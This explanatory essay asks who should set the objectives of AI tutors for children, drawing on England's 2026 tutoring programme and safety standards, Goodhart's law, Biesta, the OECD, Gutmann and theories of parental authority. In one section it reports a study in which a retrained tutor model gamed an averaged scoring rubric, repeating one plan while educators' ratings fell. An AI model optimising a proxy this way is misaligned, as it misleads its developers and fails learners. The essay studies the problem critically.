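# Choosing what an educational AI should aim at, and whose interests decide

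## What an educational AI's objective is and who sets it

An AI tutor is an AI system that teaches a child through exercises or conversation. Older tutors chose each exercise from a fixed bank based on the pupil's right and wrong answers. Many recent ones use a large language model, a system that learns from large amounts of text and can explain, ask questions and mark work in ordinary language. Governments have begun to pay for the development of AI tutors. The Department for Education's *450,000 disadvantaged pupils could benefit from AI tutoring tools* (January 2026) sets out England's plan to have such tools ready for schools by the end of 2027, chiefly to narrow the attainment gap between poorer pupils and the rest. By June, six companies had become development partners, according to Computer Weekly's *Six companies selected as AI tutoring development partners* (2026).

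An educational AI's objective is the outcome that people build, train or instruct it to bring about, such as higher test scores or a habit of reading. A teacher can leave the aims of education partly unsettled and use judgement in each lesson, but a developer is less free to do so, because training works by maximising a number, called the reward, and selling the system usually means promising a result. A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of the outcome they want. A school that wants good readers may use a reading score as its proxy, while the developer trains the tutor on a reward that scores each of its replies, as a proxy for good teaching.

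### One tutor and four places where people set its objective

In an invented case, Leah is 12 and goes to a state secondary school in England. The school has bought an AI tutor for mathematics and reading, which she uses twice a week in class and most evenings at home. People set the tutor's objective in four places: the reward, the written instructions, the company's usage figures and the purchase contract. They did this at different times and mostly without meeting, and nobody wrote the objective as a whole.

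Training comes first, when the developer adjusts a general language model so that replies that earn a high reward become more likely. Projects reward different things. *EduAlign* (2025) chose helpfulness, personalisation and creativity, while Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues, whose work *PEARL* (2026) surveys, balanced withholding the answer against teaching correctly. Developers often average several scores, but *PEARL* warns that the score that fluctuates most can then dominate the training. If marks for creativity vary widely and marks for helpfulness barely change, the tutor will mostly become more creative, even though nobody decided that creativity matters more. Skipping educational training doesn't produce a neutral tutor either, because, as *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) points out, a general model's values depend on the people who rated its answers, and even experts disagree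 about questions such as whether an AI should give a pupil emotional support. In Leah's tutor, a reply earns a higher reward when it guides her without giving the answer away.

Before Leah types anything, the tutor has also received a page or two of written instructions that she never sees. The developer instructs it to be patient and to refuse unsafe topics. The school instructs it to keep to this term's scheme of work and to flag pupils who fall behind. Some of these instructions reflect government policy. The UK government's *Edtech and AI companies invited to help build safe AI tutoring tools* requires tools in the national programme to align with the national curriculum. Instructions are far easier to change than training, so a deputy head can redirect the tutor in an afternoon, within the limits of its training.

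The company's managers judge the product by how many pupils log in, how long they stay and how many schools renew. Even if these figures are not used in training, they can shape the product, because staff try two versions of a screen and keep the one that brings more pupils back. The computer scientist Chris Piech and Lisa Einstein wrote in *A Vision of AI for Joyful Education*, an opinion piece in Scientific American from around 2020, that AI systems tended to be designed to maximise the time students spend online. They were describing an earlier generation of software and gave no usage figures. The commercial reason for tracking usage is easier to document. Contracts for educational technology have traditionally paid for a number of licences regardless of the effect on learning, according to *New Report*, an account of school purchasing by the American non-profit Digital Promise.

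A contract can name an outcome instead. The stated aim of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Tutoring Tools Pioneer Programme*, the notice for England's development contracts, is tools that "will improve the academic attainment of pupils across England, particularly the most disadvantaged". Those contracts pay for research and development with pupils a little older than Leah, and any purchase of tutors will be separate. Some American school districts go further and make part of a supplier's payment depend on whether pupils use the product and reach agreed academic goals. KQED's *How Can Schools Ensure Their Vendors Deliver Results For Students?* describes the first independent evaluation of such contracts, by the research organisation WestEd. WestEd hoped to study ten programmes but could make sound comparisons for only four, in which it compared pupils just below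 an eligibility cutoff with similar pupils just above it. Three of the four showed gains. One programme, an AI reading tutor, made second graders (aged seven or eight) substantially more likely to reach proficiency but had no measurable effect on older primary pupils. It is unclear whether the payment terms produced any of these results, since each district also got about $80,000 worth of coaching. Leah's school has agreed a simpler contract, which promises a rise in end-of-year test scores.

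These four objectives often agree, because a clear explanation of ratio serves all of them. They conflict when Leah, who has ten ratio problems due in the morning, gets stuck on the fourth and asks for the answer at nine in the evening. Another guiding question would score best under the reward. Her actual trouble is with equivalent fractions, which she never grasped at primary school, but the school's instructions keep the tutor on ratio. A manager who watches usage would rather she ended the evening pleased and came back tomorrow, and a third guiding question might make her close the tablet. The contract makes the end-of-year test matter, which favours practice on the kinds of question that appear there. If the school had promised a bonus for each pupil who passes, and Leah were already certain to pass, the company would gain nothing under the contract by teaching her more.

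### When a measure becomes a target

Each of the four objectives relies on a proxy, so each is subject to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops measuring well once people use it as a target. The law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who noticed the problem in monetary policy in the 1970s. Teaching to the test is the familiar school example. Suppose a reading test asks pupils to find the main idea in six short passages. If nobody prepares for it, the score is a fair guide to reading, because the pupils who do well are mostly those who read a lot and understand what they read. Once the school's reputation depends on the score, teachers drill the format, point out that the main idea is usually in the opening sentence, and drop the class novel to make time. Scores rise, but reading may not have improved at all, and the test no longer separates strong readers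 from well-drilled ones.

Training can do the same to an AI tutor. *The learner who does not learn* (Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz, 2026) introduces a measure of how well a tutor fits its teaching to the learner. The tutor reads a short description of a learner and plans five activities, making five choices for each, such as how hard the content should be and how much support to give. Scoring tables mark each choice between −1 and +1 according to the learner's situation, and the plan's score is the average of the 25 marks. The researchers ran a Google model on 2,000 descriptions and selected the 30 lowest-scoring plans. They then trained a second, openly available model on plans that scored highest on the tables. On those 30 cases, the average score rose from +0.05 to +0.42, but the average rating from 31 trained educators, who did not know which plans had changed, fell from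 4.46 to 3.03 on a scale of 1 to 5. Their ratings of eight unaltered plans hardly changed.

The averaging explains much of this. If each activity is scored separately and the description of the learner stays fixed, the highest-scoring plan repeats the best single set of choices five times. The retrained model produced that repetition in every case. Across 200 new descriptions, it also chose repeated practice as the task type for every learner, whatever the learner already knew. The score for the choice of task type fell from 0.24 to 0.04 while the overall average rose, so a developer watching only the average would have seen progress. Versions trained to correct one kind of decision at a time kept their variety but achieved at most about a third of the gain.

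The experiment used written cases and did not measure whether pupils learned. The retrained model's explanations had also become generic and hardly mentioned the learner, which may account for part of the fall in ratings. The result may not be a case of Goodhart's law, because the educators' ratings were unrelated to the score even before the retraining, so the measure may have been poor from the start. However, nine in ten of those early ratings were a 4 or a 5, which left little variation to compare. The point about averaging holds regardless, and it applies to any reward based on a tutor's individual moves without regard to what came before.

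### What the child wants and what is good for her

A better proxy would still leave open whose good it should track. A person's interests are what is good for her, which may differ from her preferences, meaning what she wants or would choose. At nine o'clock Leah prefers to be given the answer to problem four, but she has an interest in understanding ratio because later mathematics builds on it. She also has an interest in sleep and in not coming to hate the subject, so working out the answer herself is not necessarily better for her.

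Learners are unreliable judges of which help teaches them most. *Do AI tutors empower or enslave learners?* (Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Deslauriers and colleagues in which students in active classes learned more than students in smooth lectures but felt that they had learned less, because they mistook effort for a sign of failure. *Reflection-Satisfaction Tradeoff* (2025), a study of AI-generated hints for programming students, notes that developers generally rely on users' opinions to align a model, and that users of educational tools often favour convenience over teaching value. A tutor trained on pupils' approval may therefore end up doing the pupils' work for them.

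The person who benefits from an objective can also differ from the person who chooses it. Leah is supposed to benefit from all four of her tutor's objectives, but neither she nor her mother chose any of them. This is not wrong in itself, since patients benefit from medical standards they had no part in writing. But the people who did choose the objectives also have something to gain. The company wants renewals, the school wants good results, and ministers want a narrower attainment gap. Their assurance that an objective serves the child is therefore weaker evidence than the same assurance from someone with nothing at stake.

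The usual view is that an AI system for adults should do what its user wants, within the limits of law and safety. Adults generally know their own good better than a software company does, and when they do not, they still have the right to run their own lives. Neither reason fully applies to a 12-year-old. Her judgement is still developing, especially about consequences years away. Other people have legitimate authority over her, so a parent may set a bedtime and a school may require her to learn ratios. It is also not obvious whether "the user" is the child who types or the school that pays. And an AI tutor that she talks to most evenings for several years helps form the wants it would be following.

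How far this weakens the usual answer is open to dispute. The students in the Deslauriers experiment were at university, so adults misjudge their own learning too, and such misjudgment cannot by itself justify treating children differently. Leah also knows things that nobody else involved knows, such as that she is tired or that the last explanation made no sense to her. The World Economic Forum's *How do we align the business of GenAI with educational goals?* (2025) calls for a system that detects when students use it to bypass learning and re-engages them in the task, but also respects their emotional and social needs. At nine o'clock on that Tuesday these two demands conflict, and somebody has to rank them.

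### Efficiency without a stated aim

Tuomi (2023) argues in *Beyond Mastery* that research on AI in education has largely passed over the question of how to decide the ranking. For decades, he says, the field has mainly studied how efficient tools are and what evidence shows their impact, with too little attention to why pupils should learn the material or for whom a tool is an improvement. He reasons that efficiency means producing a given output with less waste, and waste is any output that has no value, so nobody can call a tutor efficient without first deciding what is valuable. Suppose Leah wanders off from a ratio problem to ask why an hour has sixty minutes. She is wasting time if the desired output is performance on the end-of-year test, but this may be her most valuable half-hour of the week if the desired output is curiosity about numbers.

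Tuomi's main example is mastery learning, the psychologist Benjamin Bloom's method of giving pupils corrective help until they have mastered each unit. Bloom left teachers to decide what pupils should master. In Tuomi's reading, many researchers working on AI tutors aim to deliver this method on a large scale while taking the content as given. Tuomi contrasts this approach with three purposes of education distinguished by the educational philosopher Gert Biesta. Qualification gives people the knowledge and skills to do particular things, socialisation brings them into existing traditions and ways of living, and subjectification helps them exist as people in their own right. An end-of-year test in mathematics and reading mainly measures qualification.

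A researcher could answer that elected governments rightly set the curriculum while engineers find good ways to teach it, and that it would be worse if engineers chose the aims. This is an objection to Tuomi's proposal that outcomes should differ from learner to learner, since somebody, quite possibly the software company, would then have to choose Leah's. It is a weaker objection to his diagnosis, because a curriculum can require pupils to learn ratio without settling whether the tutor's reward should drop when it gives an answer away, or whether the company should count Leah's minutes. Engineers and managers are already choosing aims when they decide such things. Tuomi regards setting objectives as a political process, and he wants people to discuss and negotiate them openly.

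Finkelstein (2025), in *A principled way to think about AI in education*, turns a similar demand into a working rule. His "Principle 0", which comes before any advice about tools, is to know why one is acting, whether designing a whole system or a single class activity. He names three families of goals, ranked in this order: developing individuals, sustaining a society, and preparing people for work. He accepts that others may rank them differently and warns that goals can contradict one another. Finkelstein writes mainly about universities, where the students are adults who chose to attend, so his ranking needs a separate defence for a 12-year-old in compulsory schooling, but the rule needs little adapting. Shen (2025), in *Bidirectional Human–AI Alignment in Education for Trustworthy Learning Environments*, adds a practical reason for the rule: people who have made the desired outcomes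 explicit can better judge whether a product helps pupils learn or is merely a novelty.

England's tutoring programme partly follows the rule. The contracts name attainment as the aim, and the award notice from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology provides for a quality standard that the department will own and share with the wider market. The suppliers will own new intellectual property in the prototype tutors and will not have to share it widely. If that property includes the reward used in training, a school will be able to read what its tutor is supposed to achieve but may not be able to find out what the developer trained it to do.

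## What states, schools and companies want from it

England's development contracts name attainment as their aim, but the institutions behind an AI tutor also have other aims. Governments want citizens who can live together and workers whom employers will hire. They also want poorer children to have the same chances as richer ones, at a cost taxpayers will accept. Schools share these aims and also want order. Order has long been part of schooling for obedience, but it also has an everyday use. Leah's teacher can help the four pupils who are stuck only if the other twenty-six are working quietly. Companies need pupils to use the product and schools to keep paying for it.

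### Biesta's three functions of education

Biesta's division of education into qualification, socialisation and subjectification, which Tuomi contrasted with mastery learning, helps to sort these aims. *Risking Ourselves in Education* (2020) argues that education has effects of all three kinds whether or not anyone plans them. Even a lesson in skills presents the world in a certain way, marks some things as valuable, and enlarges or restricts what the pupil can do. Designers of education should therefore decide what they want to achieve in each domain. A developer who says that a tutor "only teaches mathematics" has not decided how it should affect socialisation and subjectification, though it will affect both.

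Qualification, in this sense, happens when Leah learns to share £60 in the ratio 2:3. *Gert Biesta on the three purposes of education* (Carrigan, 2024) quotes a later definition in which qualification prepares people for daily life as citizens as well as for work, so it would include using ratios to check a politician's claim about tax. Socialisation happens when the tutor keeps asking Leah to set out her working so that someone else could check it, as mathematicians do for each other. It also happens, less deliberately, if nearly all her problems concern prices and profits and she concludes that mathematics is for making money.

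Subjectification, for Biesta, means that the pupil exists as the subject of her own life, able to act or to refrain, and not only as the object of what other people want from her. His example is Homer Lane, who ran a residential school in Dorset from 1913 to 1918 for young people, most of whom had criminal convictions. Jason, a 16-year-old pupil, told Lane that he would like to smash the school's teacups. Lane gave him a poker, and Jason smashed some. Lane then put his own watch in Jason's hand and dared him to smash that too. Jason put it down, and the next morning he asked for work so he could pay for the cups. The example matters to Biesta because Lane left the decision to Jason, who could have smashed the watch.

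A tutor could do something similar on a small scale. Once Leah has made a real attempt at problem four, it could offer her the full solution, mention that her teacher uses the homework to plan Thursday's lesson, and let her decide whether to look. But if the developer added a reward for every pupil who chose to carry on alone, training would make the tutor better at steering pupils towards that choice, and the decision would no longer be theirs in Biesta's sense. He rejects the idea of producing subjects because people made to somebody else's specification are objects of that person's plan. Subjectification is therefore a poor metric to maximise, although a developer can still avoid designs that undermine it.

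Most institutional aims fall under the other two headings, qualification and socialisation. Attainment and a skilled workforce belong to qualification, while citizenship and order belong mainly to socialisation. Lower cost and company revenue fall outside the scheme because they are benefits to an institution rather than effects on the pupil. *Rethinking Subjectification* (Thompson, 2024) explores a tension between Biesta's idea of education's purpose and the function education has had historically. It is fair to doubt whether school systems that developed to build nations and supply workers will also encourage a freedom that pupils might use to reject both aims.

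Biesta also objects to naming "learning" as an aim, because the word doesn't specify what pupils should learn, for what purpose or from whom. Official claims for AI tutors often omit the same details.

### The plan for 450,000 pupils

The Department for Education hopes its tutoring plan of 26 January 2026 will close the attainment gap between disadvantaged pupils and others in England. About one in four disadvantaged pupils achieves grade 5 or above in both English and mathematics at GCSE, the exams taken at 16, compared with more than half of other pupils. Families with money can buy private tutoring, and ministers want software to give the rest something comparable.

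Closing a gap and raising attainment are different objectives. Suppose that 25 per cent of poorer pupils and 52 per cent of the others reach grade 5 (round figures close to the real ones), and that a tutor open to everyone raises both figures by ten points. Attainment rises, but the gap is still 27 points. If better-off pupils have quieter homes and use the tutor more, the gap grows. A school could meet an objective that mentioned only the gap by holding back its strongest pupils. The department plainly does not want that, because it also expects the tools to push the most able pupils further. The announcement gives no rule for choosing between the two aims when a developer can improve the tutor for only one group.

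The figure of 450,000 counts the pupils on free school meals in Years 9 to 11 (aged 13 to 16) who could use the tools each year, not how many are expected to learn more. By April the UK government had narrowed development to Years 9 and 10 but was still using the same figure. One-to-one tutoring is said to be able to speed up a pupil's learning by around five months. The Department for Education's goal is for AI tutors to reach a similar level of quality, but that gain has not yet been shown for the software. The department intends to measure the effect on learning outcomes in school trials. Its own account counts eight selected companies, while Computer Weekly reported six.

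Cost is a large part of the attraction. Private tutoring can cost a family hundreds or thousands of pounds a year. The April tender offered £300,000 to each of up to eight companies, at most £2.4 million in total, or a little over £5 for each of the 450,000 pupils. This covers only development and early testing, so the real cost per pupil will be higher, but it would still have to rise a long way to match that of a human tutor. A cheap AI tutor that is somewhat worse than a person may be well worth buying for a pupil like Leah if she would otherwise have no tutor, but it may leave her worse off if her school uses it to replace a teaching assistant. The government says that the tools will complement teachers, and whether they do will depend on school budgets as well as on the software.

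### England's safety standards

A week before it announced the plan, the Department for Education updated its standards for AI products in education. The standards, *Generative AI* (2026), are guidance for developers and suppliers, and the tender required companies in the tutoring programme to comply with them. *The DfE updates its Gen AI product safety standards*, a summary by the law firm Stone King, links the four new sections to four risks: pupils letting the system think for them, dependence on it in place of human relationships, harm to users in distress, and exploitation for commercial gain.

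On cognitive development, the department expects a tutor to withhold final answers, full solutions and complete worked examples by default. The tutor should start with hints, ask the pupil to try a first step or explain what she understands, and show a full solution only after a genuine attempt. It should also detect and report attempts to hand over the work, such as pasting text into an answer box or clicking to reveal a solution. The department allows exceptions in specific cases, including the review of prior knowledge. Leah may need an exception for her fractions, because many teachers introduce a topic with a full worked example.

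The emotional and social standards discourage any suggestion that the tutor is a person. It should avoid "I think" and have no name or character that implies a personality, except in short, clearly marked role-play such as language practice. It should not invite talk about feelings or try to build a personal relationship. Sessions need time limits that the pupil cannot override, and the tutor must not change how it responds when the pupil tries to leave. Persistent questioning also counts as prolonging a session unless it has a clear teaching purpose.

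The tutor has a duty to look for signs of mental distress, such as references to self-harm, a sudden rise in requests for help, heavy use at night and repeated refusal to end a session. It should direct the pupil to human help and, in more serious cases, alert the member of staff responsible for safeguarding. It should avoid language that endorses distressing beliefs or treats the pupil as ill.

The department rules out manipulation, including flattery, unjustified confidence, guilt, threats and pressure such as "Your peers have already completed this task". It allows completion badges but not promises that link a task to the pupil's personal worth or social status. Suppliers may not mix advertisements into teaching, steer users towards paid options through biased layouts, or design interactions to prolong use "for increased engagement or revenue".

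These rules would settle part of what Leah's tutor should do at nine in the evening. Leah would have to attempt problem four before seeing the solution, and the tutor would need a teaching reason to ask a third guiding question. A time limit might end the session before either happened. The rules would not settle whether the tutor should move from ratio to fractions. Most of the standards are limits like these, and a tutor could respect all of them while aiming at test scores, curiosity or something else. One standard goes further and requires developers to publish a child-development impact plan with their design hypotheses, outcome measures and review dates. That comes close to publishing an objective, though not the reward used in training.

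Davies (2026), in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, reports that many of the changes reflect discussions with pupils about AI in education. He has a stake in this claim because he writes for Connected by Data, which published the pupils' views. He also suspected that many tools already in schools would fall short of the new sections.

### The OECD's alternative to human capital

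Both English documents take the curriculum largely as given. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that runs the PISA tests of 15-year-olds, is reconsidering what schooling is for. Its *Education for Human Flourishing* draws on discussions since 2020 with seven school systems that do well in PISA. It criticises the human capital model, which treats skills and knowledge as a source of future production and earnings.

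The OECD's draft *PISA High Performing Systems for Tomorrow* (2024) traces the origins of the human capital model. Modern school systems began with individual autonomy and nation-building among their aims, and industrialisation made preparation for the labour market central. The draft cites the economists Goldin and Katz, who found that inequality in the United States fell between 1900 and 1975, when the supply of educated people grew faster than the demand created by new technology, and rose between 1975 and 2000, when demand grew faster. Supporters of the human capital model were therefore concerned with equality as well as employers' needs from early on.

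The draft's criticisms are that economic growth has done too much harm to societies and the planet, that examinations and degrees sort young people into winners and losers, and that many people say their lives lack meaning. They differ in strength. The harm from growth is a reason to change the economy, but a less destructive economy would still need engineers and nurses. The complaint about meaning is serious, but the draft concedes that the human capital model did not cause the loss of meaning. The criticism of sorting bears most directly on schools. The draft reports both the philosopher Michael Sandel's attack on meritocracy and Adrian Wooldridge's defence of it, and even Wooldridge concedes that cognitive skill is too narrow a measure of merit. The draft also points to flat PISA science results between 2006 and 2015, but a defender of the model could take these as a reason to teach science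 better.

The final framework has five competencies, up from three in the draft. In *Education for human flourishing*, Thomson describes each one for the Cultural Learning Alliance, which promotes arts education. The examples from Leah's case are invented.

| Competency | What it involves | What Leah might do |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive problem-solving | Handling new problems where routine methods fail | Use ratio to plan a meal for 40 without a worked method |
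| Ethical competence | Noticing, reasoning about and acting on the claims of others | Argue whether to split a prize by hours worked or by need |
| Understanding the world | Bringing together indigenous, religious, modern and postmodern outlooks | Find out why an hour has sixty minutes and how other cultures have measured time |
| Appreciating the world | Experiencing beauty in nature and the arts, including by making things | Draw a pattern built on a fixed ratio |
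| Acting in the world | Finding a purpose and doing something about it | Measure the canteen's food waste and propose a change |

Acting in the world is the central competency, and all five depend on mathematics, science, reading, social skills and well-being. The OECD regards the competencies as qualities that emerge from the whole curriculum, which makes them awkward objectives for a single tutor. Leah's evening sessions could contribute to her sense of purpose, but a score from one session could hardly show this. The draft nevertheless calls its competencies measurable, and the OECD intends the framework to shape the long-term direction of PISA. If countries begin to compete on a score for ethical competence, schools will have the same reason to coach students for it as they now have for reading.

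### Gutmann's case for shared authority

A government that had to choose between the OECD's list and a plain rise in GCSE grades would need some right to make the choice for other people's children. The American political philosopher Amy Gutmann defended such a right in her book *Democratic Education*. Gutmann, in *Democracy & Democratic Education*, an article of 1993, gives a compact version, which runs roughly as follows:

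1. Education is a form of governing, because it involves authority over the young.
2. Reasonable people disagree about how to use that authority. Some put individual freedom first and others civic virtue, and no education can maximise both.
3. No single group may settle the disagreement alone. A state that teaches one complete idea of the good life represses people who reject it, while a strictly neutral state overrides citizens who reasonably want schools to teach virtue. Parents and experts have no exclusive authority either.
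4. Citizens who will live together with the results should therefore share the authority, deciding through democratic deliberation and leaving a part to parents and to teachers.
5. Today's children are future citizens with the same claim to take part, so the present majority may not leave them unable to do so.

She concludes that citizens may shape schooling together, and may favour some virtues over others, if every child grows up able to take part in the same process. She calls this conscious social reproduction rather than replication, because each generation may change what it inherited.

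Two limits follow from the fifth premise. Non-repression bars the state and any group within it from using education to restrict rational consideration of different ways of life. It also requires the state to develop pupils' capacity for such consideration. Non-discrimination forbids denying anyone an educational good on grounds irrelevant to that good's legitimate social purpose, so no child who can be educated may be shut out of an education adequate for democratic politics. *Republican Citizenship* (1988), a law-review essay on the book, treats both as constraints on democratic authority. Gutmann rejects the view that the state should be neutral, and neither limit depends on it.

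The step from the third premise to the fourth can be challenged, because disagreement could equally be a reason to let each family decide for its own children. Gutmann answers that families can be repressive too, and that a government that left everything to them would abandon its responsibility to the children. This supports some public authority over schooling, but does not show how much there should be.

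The limits let a majority narrow the curriculum, but only so far. Suppose a majority decides that schools and their AI tutors should teach only English, mathematics and science. Losing music alone would not breach non-repression, because pupils would lose something valuable but could still weigh up rival ways of life. If the vote also removes history, literature and every chance to discuss disputed questions, it does breach the principle, because the state is no longer developing pupils' capacity to deliberate. Adding civics quizzes to the tutor would not be enough. Gutmann cites studies in which conventional civics and history courses in American schools had little effect on political knowledge, interest or tolerance. She prefers lessons like one in Brooklyn, where pupils argued about whether the United States had been right to drop the atomic bomb on Hiroshima.

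Non-discrimination matters when only some pupils get the narrow curriculum. If Leah's poorer classmates miss history twice a week to catch up with the tutor while everyone else stays in the lesson, family income determines who learns to argue about the past. A few weeks of this might be defensible, since a person who cannot follow percentages will struggle to judge a government's budget, but a permanent arrangement would be very hard to defend.

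Both limits would still allow a dull curriculum that left pupils anxious and bored, as long as they finished school able to take part in politics. Gutmann's view is consistent with this, because she holds that there are independent standards for a person's best interests. A democratic decision can therefore be legitimate and still be bad for Leah.

An objective set by a vendor raises a different difficulty, because nobody voted on it. Florida International University's *A Quick Introduction to “Deliberative Democracy” and Democratic Education* quotes Gutmann's view that enforcing any moral ideal of education without citizens' consent "subverts democracy". Taken literally, that might rule out every textbook. Her remarks on privatisation suggest a more workable test. Private bodies may run schools, or even police forces, but governments remain responsible for the public purposes. Ministers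 can delegate to a department, the department to schools, and schools to a supplier, as long as someone answerable to the public can find out what the supplier chose and change it.

Leah's tutor partly passes this test. Its reward for guiding her without giving away the answer fits standards the department has published, but its maker's interest in longer sessions serves no purpose that a public body has adopted. If the company keeps the reward secret, officials cannot tell which of these aims has shaped the tutor more. Teachers also cannot skip the tutor's training as they would a bad chapter in a textbook, because it affects every reply.

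### What a company can claim, and why it counts minutes

A company has some claims on the school. It can expect payment under its contract, and it can refuse to build something it considers harmful. It may also know more than the school about which explanations of ratio work, and the school should listen to it on that. But neither these claims nor its knowledge of teaching methods gives the company a say in what Leah's education is for.

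Leah did not choose her tutor and cannot walk out of a mathematics lesson to avoid it, so the company cannot easily argue that she consents to its design by using it, as readers accept a novelist's purposes. The argument works better when a family picks a tutor with a declared purpose, such as one that a religious charity runs, but then the authority comes from the parents. A company's solvency matters to pupils because they lose their tutor if the company fails during the school year. That is a good reason for the school to pay a fair price, but it does not entitle the company to design the tutor so that Leah brings in more money.

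Revenue can still influence the design through time spent, a measure that companies find practical. Software records minutes automatically and at almost no cost, while learning takes months to show and needs a test. Minutes also respond quickly to small changes in the design. Suppose the company tries two versions of Leah's evening session. In one, the tutor spots her trouble with fractions and she finishes in 12 minutes. In the other, it chats between problems and she takes 25. Within a week the company can see that pupils spend longer on the chattier version, but nobody will know until the summer which group understands ratio better. Time spent is also easy to defend in a sales meeting, because pupils do need practice and a tutor they use a lot looks useful.

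Companies selling educational AI are probably under less pressure to maximise time spent than media companies that rely on advertising. A school licence usually brings in the same sum whether a pupil uses the product for 12 minutes or 25, and each reply from a large language model costs the company money. The company still needs enough visible use to secure a renewal, since a head teacher who finds half the licences idle may cancel them. It has more reason to make the product a habit when families pay month by month.

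Low use can be a problem for pupils too, because they learn nothing from a tutor they don't open. The Department for Education expects products to record how long each pupil uses them and to show teachers the figures. A teacher who sees that Leah spent 25 minutes on homework that took her classmates 12 can ask her what went wrong. A product team with a target for minutes of use would count her longer session as a success.

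## How much weight parents' preferences should have

Leah's mother chose none of the tutor's objectives, but suppose the company adds settings that let parents decide how long their child works each evening and which topics the tutor covers. Leah's mother wants four hours of practice a day because she hopes Leah will get into a selective sixth form. The parents of Leah's classmate Caleb believe God created each kind of animal separately, so they want the tutor to leave evolution out of its reading passages and its new science lessons. Whether the company should offer either setting depends on why parents have authority over a child's education, because each justification for that authority also limits it.

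### Why parents have authority

The most familiar justification for giving weight to parents' preferences is that parents usually know their child best and care most about her. A 12-year-old cannot yet make every decision about her education well, so somebody has to make some of them for her. That should be whoever is most likely to decide well, which usually means her parents.

On this argument, a parent's preference is evidence of what is good for the child, and that evidence can be strong on one subject and weak on another. Leah's mother knows that Leah takes nothing in after nine o'clock and is ashamed of being behind, but she may not know that Leah's trouble with ratio goes back to equivalent fractions. The political theorist Adam Swift, in *Parents' Rights, Children's Religion*, accepts that parents may be especially well placed to notice a child's developing talents, but he also thinks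 that schools exist partly because parents cannot be expected to teach subjects such as science and mathematics properly on their own. If knowledge were all that mattered, the company would also have a good claim to authority, since it has a list of every mistake Leah has made. But it lacks her parents' care for her and has a commercial interest in renewals.

Some parents would say that this misses the point, because raising a child is part of their own life and not only a service to her. The American political theorist William Galston, in *Parents, Government, and Children*, defends a version of this view. He starts from expressive liberty, the freedom to live in line with one's deepest understanding of what gives life meaning. The argument runs roughly as follows:

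1. Everyone has a weighty interest in expressive liberty.
2. Raising children according to one's deepest convictions is an important part of living by them.
3. A state that restricts expressive liberty must justify the restriction, a burden of proof that Galston (2004) sets out in a lecture on freedom of conscience.
4. Parents' convictions may therefore shape what their children learn, unless the state has a good enough reason to prevent it.

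Galston thinks a parent's convictions matter in their own right, even when they do nothing for the child. Their weight is limited, because he also considers the child's interest in developing and the state's interest in capable citizens, and he would not let parents raise a child to be servile. But he doubts that children have a right to an open future, which is Feinberg's idea that a child's important life choices should stay available until she can make them.

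The usual objection is that freedom to live by one's convictions covers only one's own life. Parental rights, as Swift points out, are rights over someone else, who cannot leave and has just as much interest in judging for herself how to live. A defender of expressive liberty can answer that somebody will shape the child anyway. If Leah's mother had no influence over the tutor, the company and the Department for Education would still have theirs. That is a good reason for a child to have several influences, but it does not show that her parents' should prevail.

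The idea of parents as trustees goes back at least to John Locke. A trustee holds authority over another person's affairs and must use it for that person's good. Someone who manages a pension fund may not invest it in his brother's restaurant because he likes the food. Applied to parents, the argument is:

1. Authority over another person needs a justification, especially if she did not agree to it and cannot leave.
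2. The justification for authority over a child is that she cannot yet look after her own interests.
3. Authority reaches no further than its justification.
4. Parents may therefore direct a child only where this serves her interests, including her interest in learning to run her own life, and their authority shrinks as she grows up.

Swift allows a father to choose a holiday in the mountains because he likes climbing, though this view, taken strictly, would forbid it. The children benefit from a holiday, and parents have lives of their own, so a parent may choose the destination to suit his own tastes as long as he still meets his duties to the children.

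### Brighouse and Swift on what families are for

In *Family Values* (2014), Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift give the fullest modern account of parents as trustees. They ask why children should have parents at all, when a state could raise them in well-run institutions. They answer that families produce "familial relationship goods", benefits that come from a close relationship between a child and a particular adult with authority over her.

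*Family Values Reconsidered* (Brighouse and Swift, 2017), a reply to critics, appeals to five interests of children. Four concern physical, cognitive, emotional and moral development, and the fifth is the quality of childhood. An institution could provide food and safety, but self-control and empathy are harder to teach there, because children learn them largely from adults they love and want to resemble. Swift adds that those adults need room to be spontaneous. A carer who chose every supper and bedtime story from an official manual would not give the child the same thing.

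Adults benefit from family life too. Swift imagines robots that could raise children as well as parents do, or slightly better, and thinks people could still reasonably want to keep families. For many adults, caring for a child who loves and depends on them is an irreplaceable part of a good life. This explains why it is acceptable for adults to become parents, but it gives them no extra power over the child, because the relationship that is good for them is the one the child needs.

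*Advantage, Authority, Autonomy and Continuity* (2015) describes parents' rights as the minimum compatible with a relationship that produces these goods. In *Family Values & Social Justice* (2007), Brighouse and Swift apply this test to the ways parents pass on advantages. A father who reads his daughter a bedtime story gives her a head start over children whose parents do not read to them. He also gives her his full attention and something to talk about together, so the state should not interfere. Paying for an elite private school gives her a head start too, but the value of their relationship does not depend on it, so the state could restrict such spending without damaging family life. Brighouse and Swift make an exception for children whose prospects would otherwise be unfairly poor, so a low-income family that buys private tuition may not be treating anyone unjustly.

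Leah's mother is much like the father with the storybook when she sits beside Leah and puzzles over problem four with her, but she is more like the parent paying school fees when she leaves Leah alone with the tutor for four hours so that Leah can get ahead of other applicants.

The same reasoning limits control over a child's values. Parents must teach some values, such as honesty and fairness, because other people's lives depend on them. Religion is different, since reasonable people disagree about it and the child will have to make up her own mind. Brighouse and Swift distinguish between a parent who shows her faith without thinking about it, one who takes her child to church to show the child what matters to the parent, and one who sets out to make her child a believer. They defend unplanned sharing because a parent who constantly censored herself would become distant. They also defend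 some deliberate sharing, but admit that their book did not clearly separate it from trying to change the child's beliefs.

Swift is stricter in his later article, where he argues that a parent exceeds her authority if she uses it to steer a child towards a religion, or towards atheism, even if the child grows up able to think for herself. He concludes that a government could ban schools that steer children in this way without violating any parent's rights. Where such schools exist, a parent may still be justified in choosing one if the alternatives are bad enough.

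Few parents would accept so narrow a role, and the argument for it depends on the claim that a parent can be close to a child without steering her. The philosopher Andrée-Anne Cormier suggests that some religious parents can connect authentically with their children only by baptising them and teaching them the faith. Brighouse and Swift reply that such parents may have misunderstood their duties. Otherwise, what a parent may do to a child would depend on what that parent needed to feel close. The reply is fair as a point about what parents are justified in doing, but it does little for a child whose parents do believe this. Swift concedes that when a mother is convinced her child faces damnation, every option has a moral drawback. He would not send officials into the home, because families need privacy to be close, even though some parents will misuse it.

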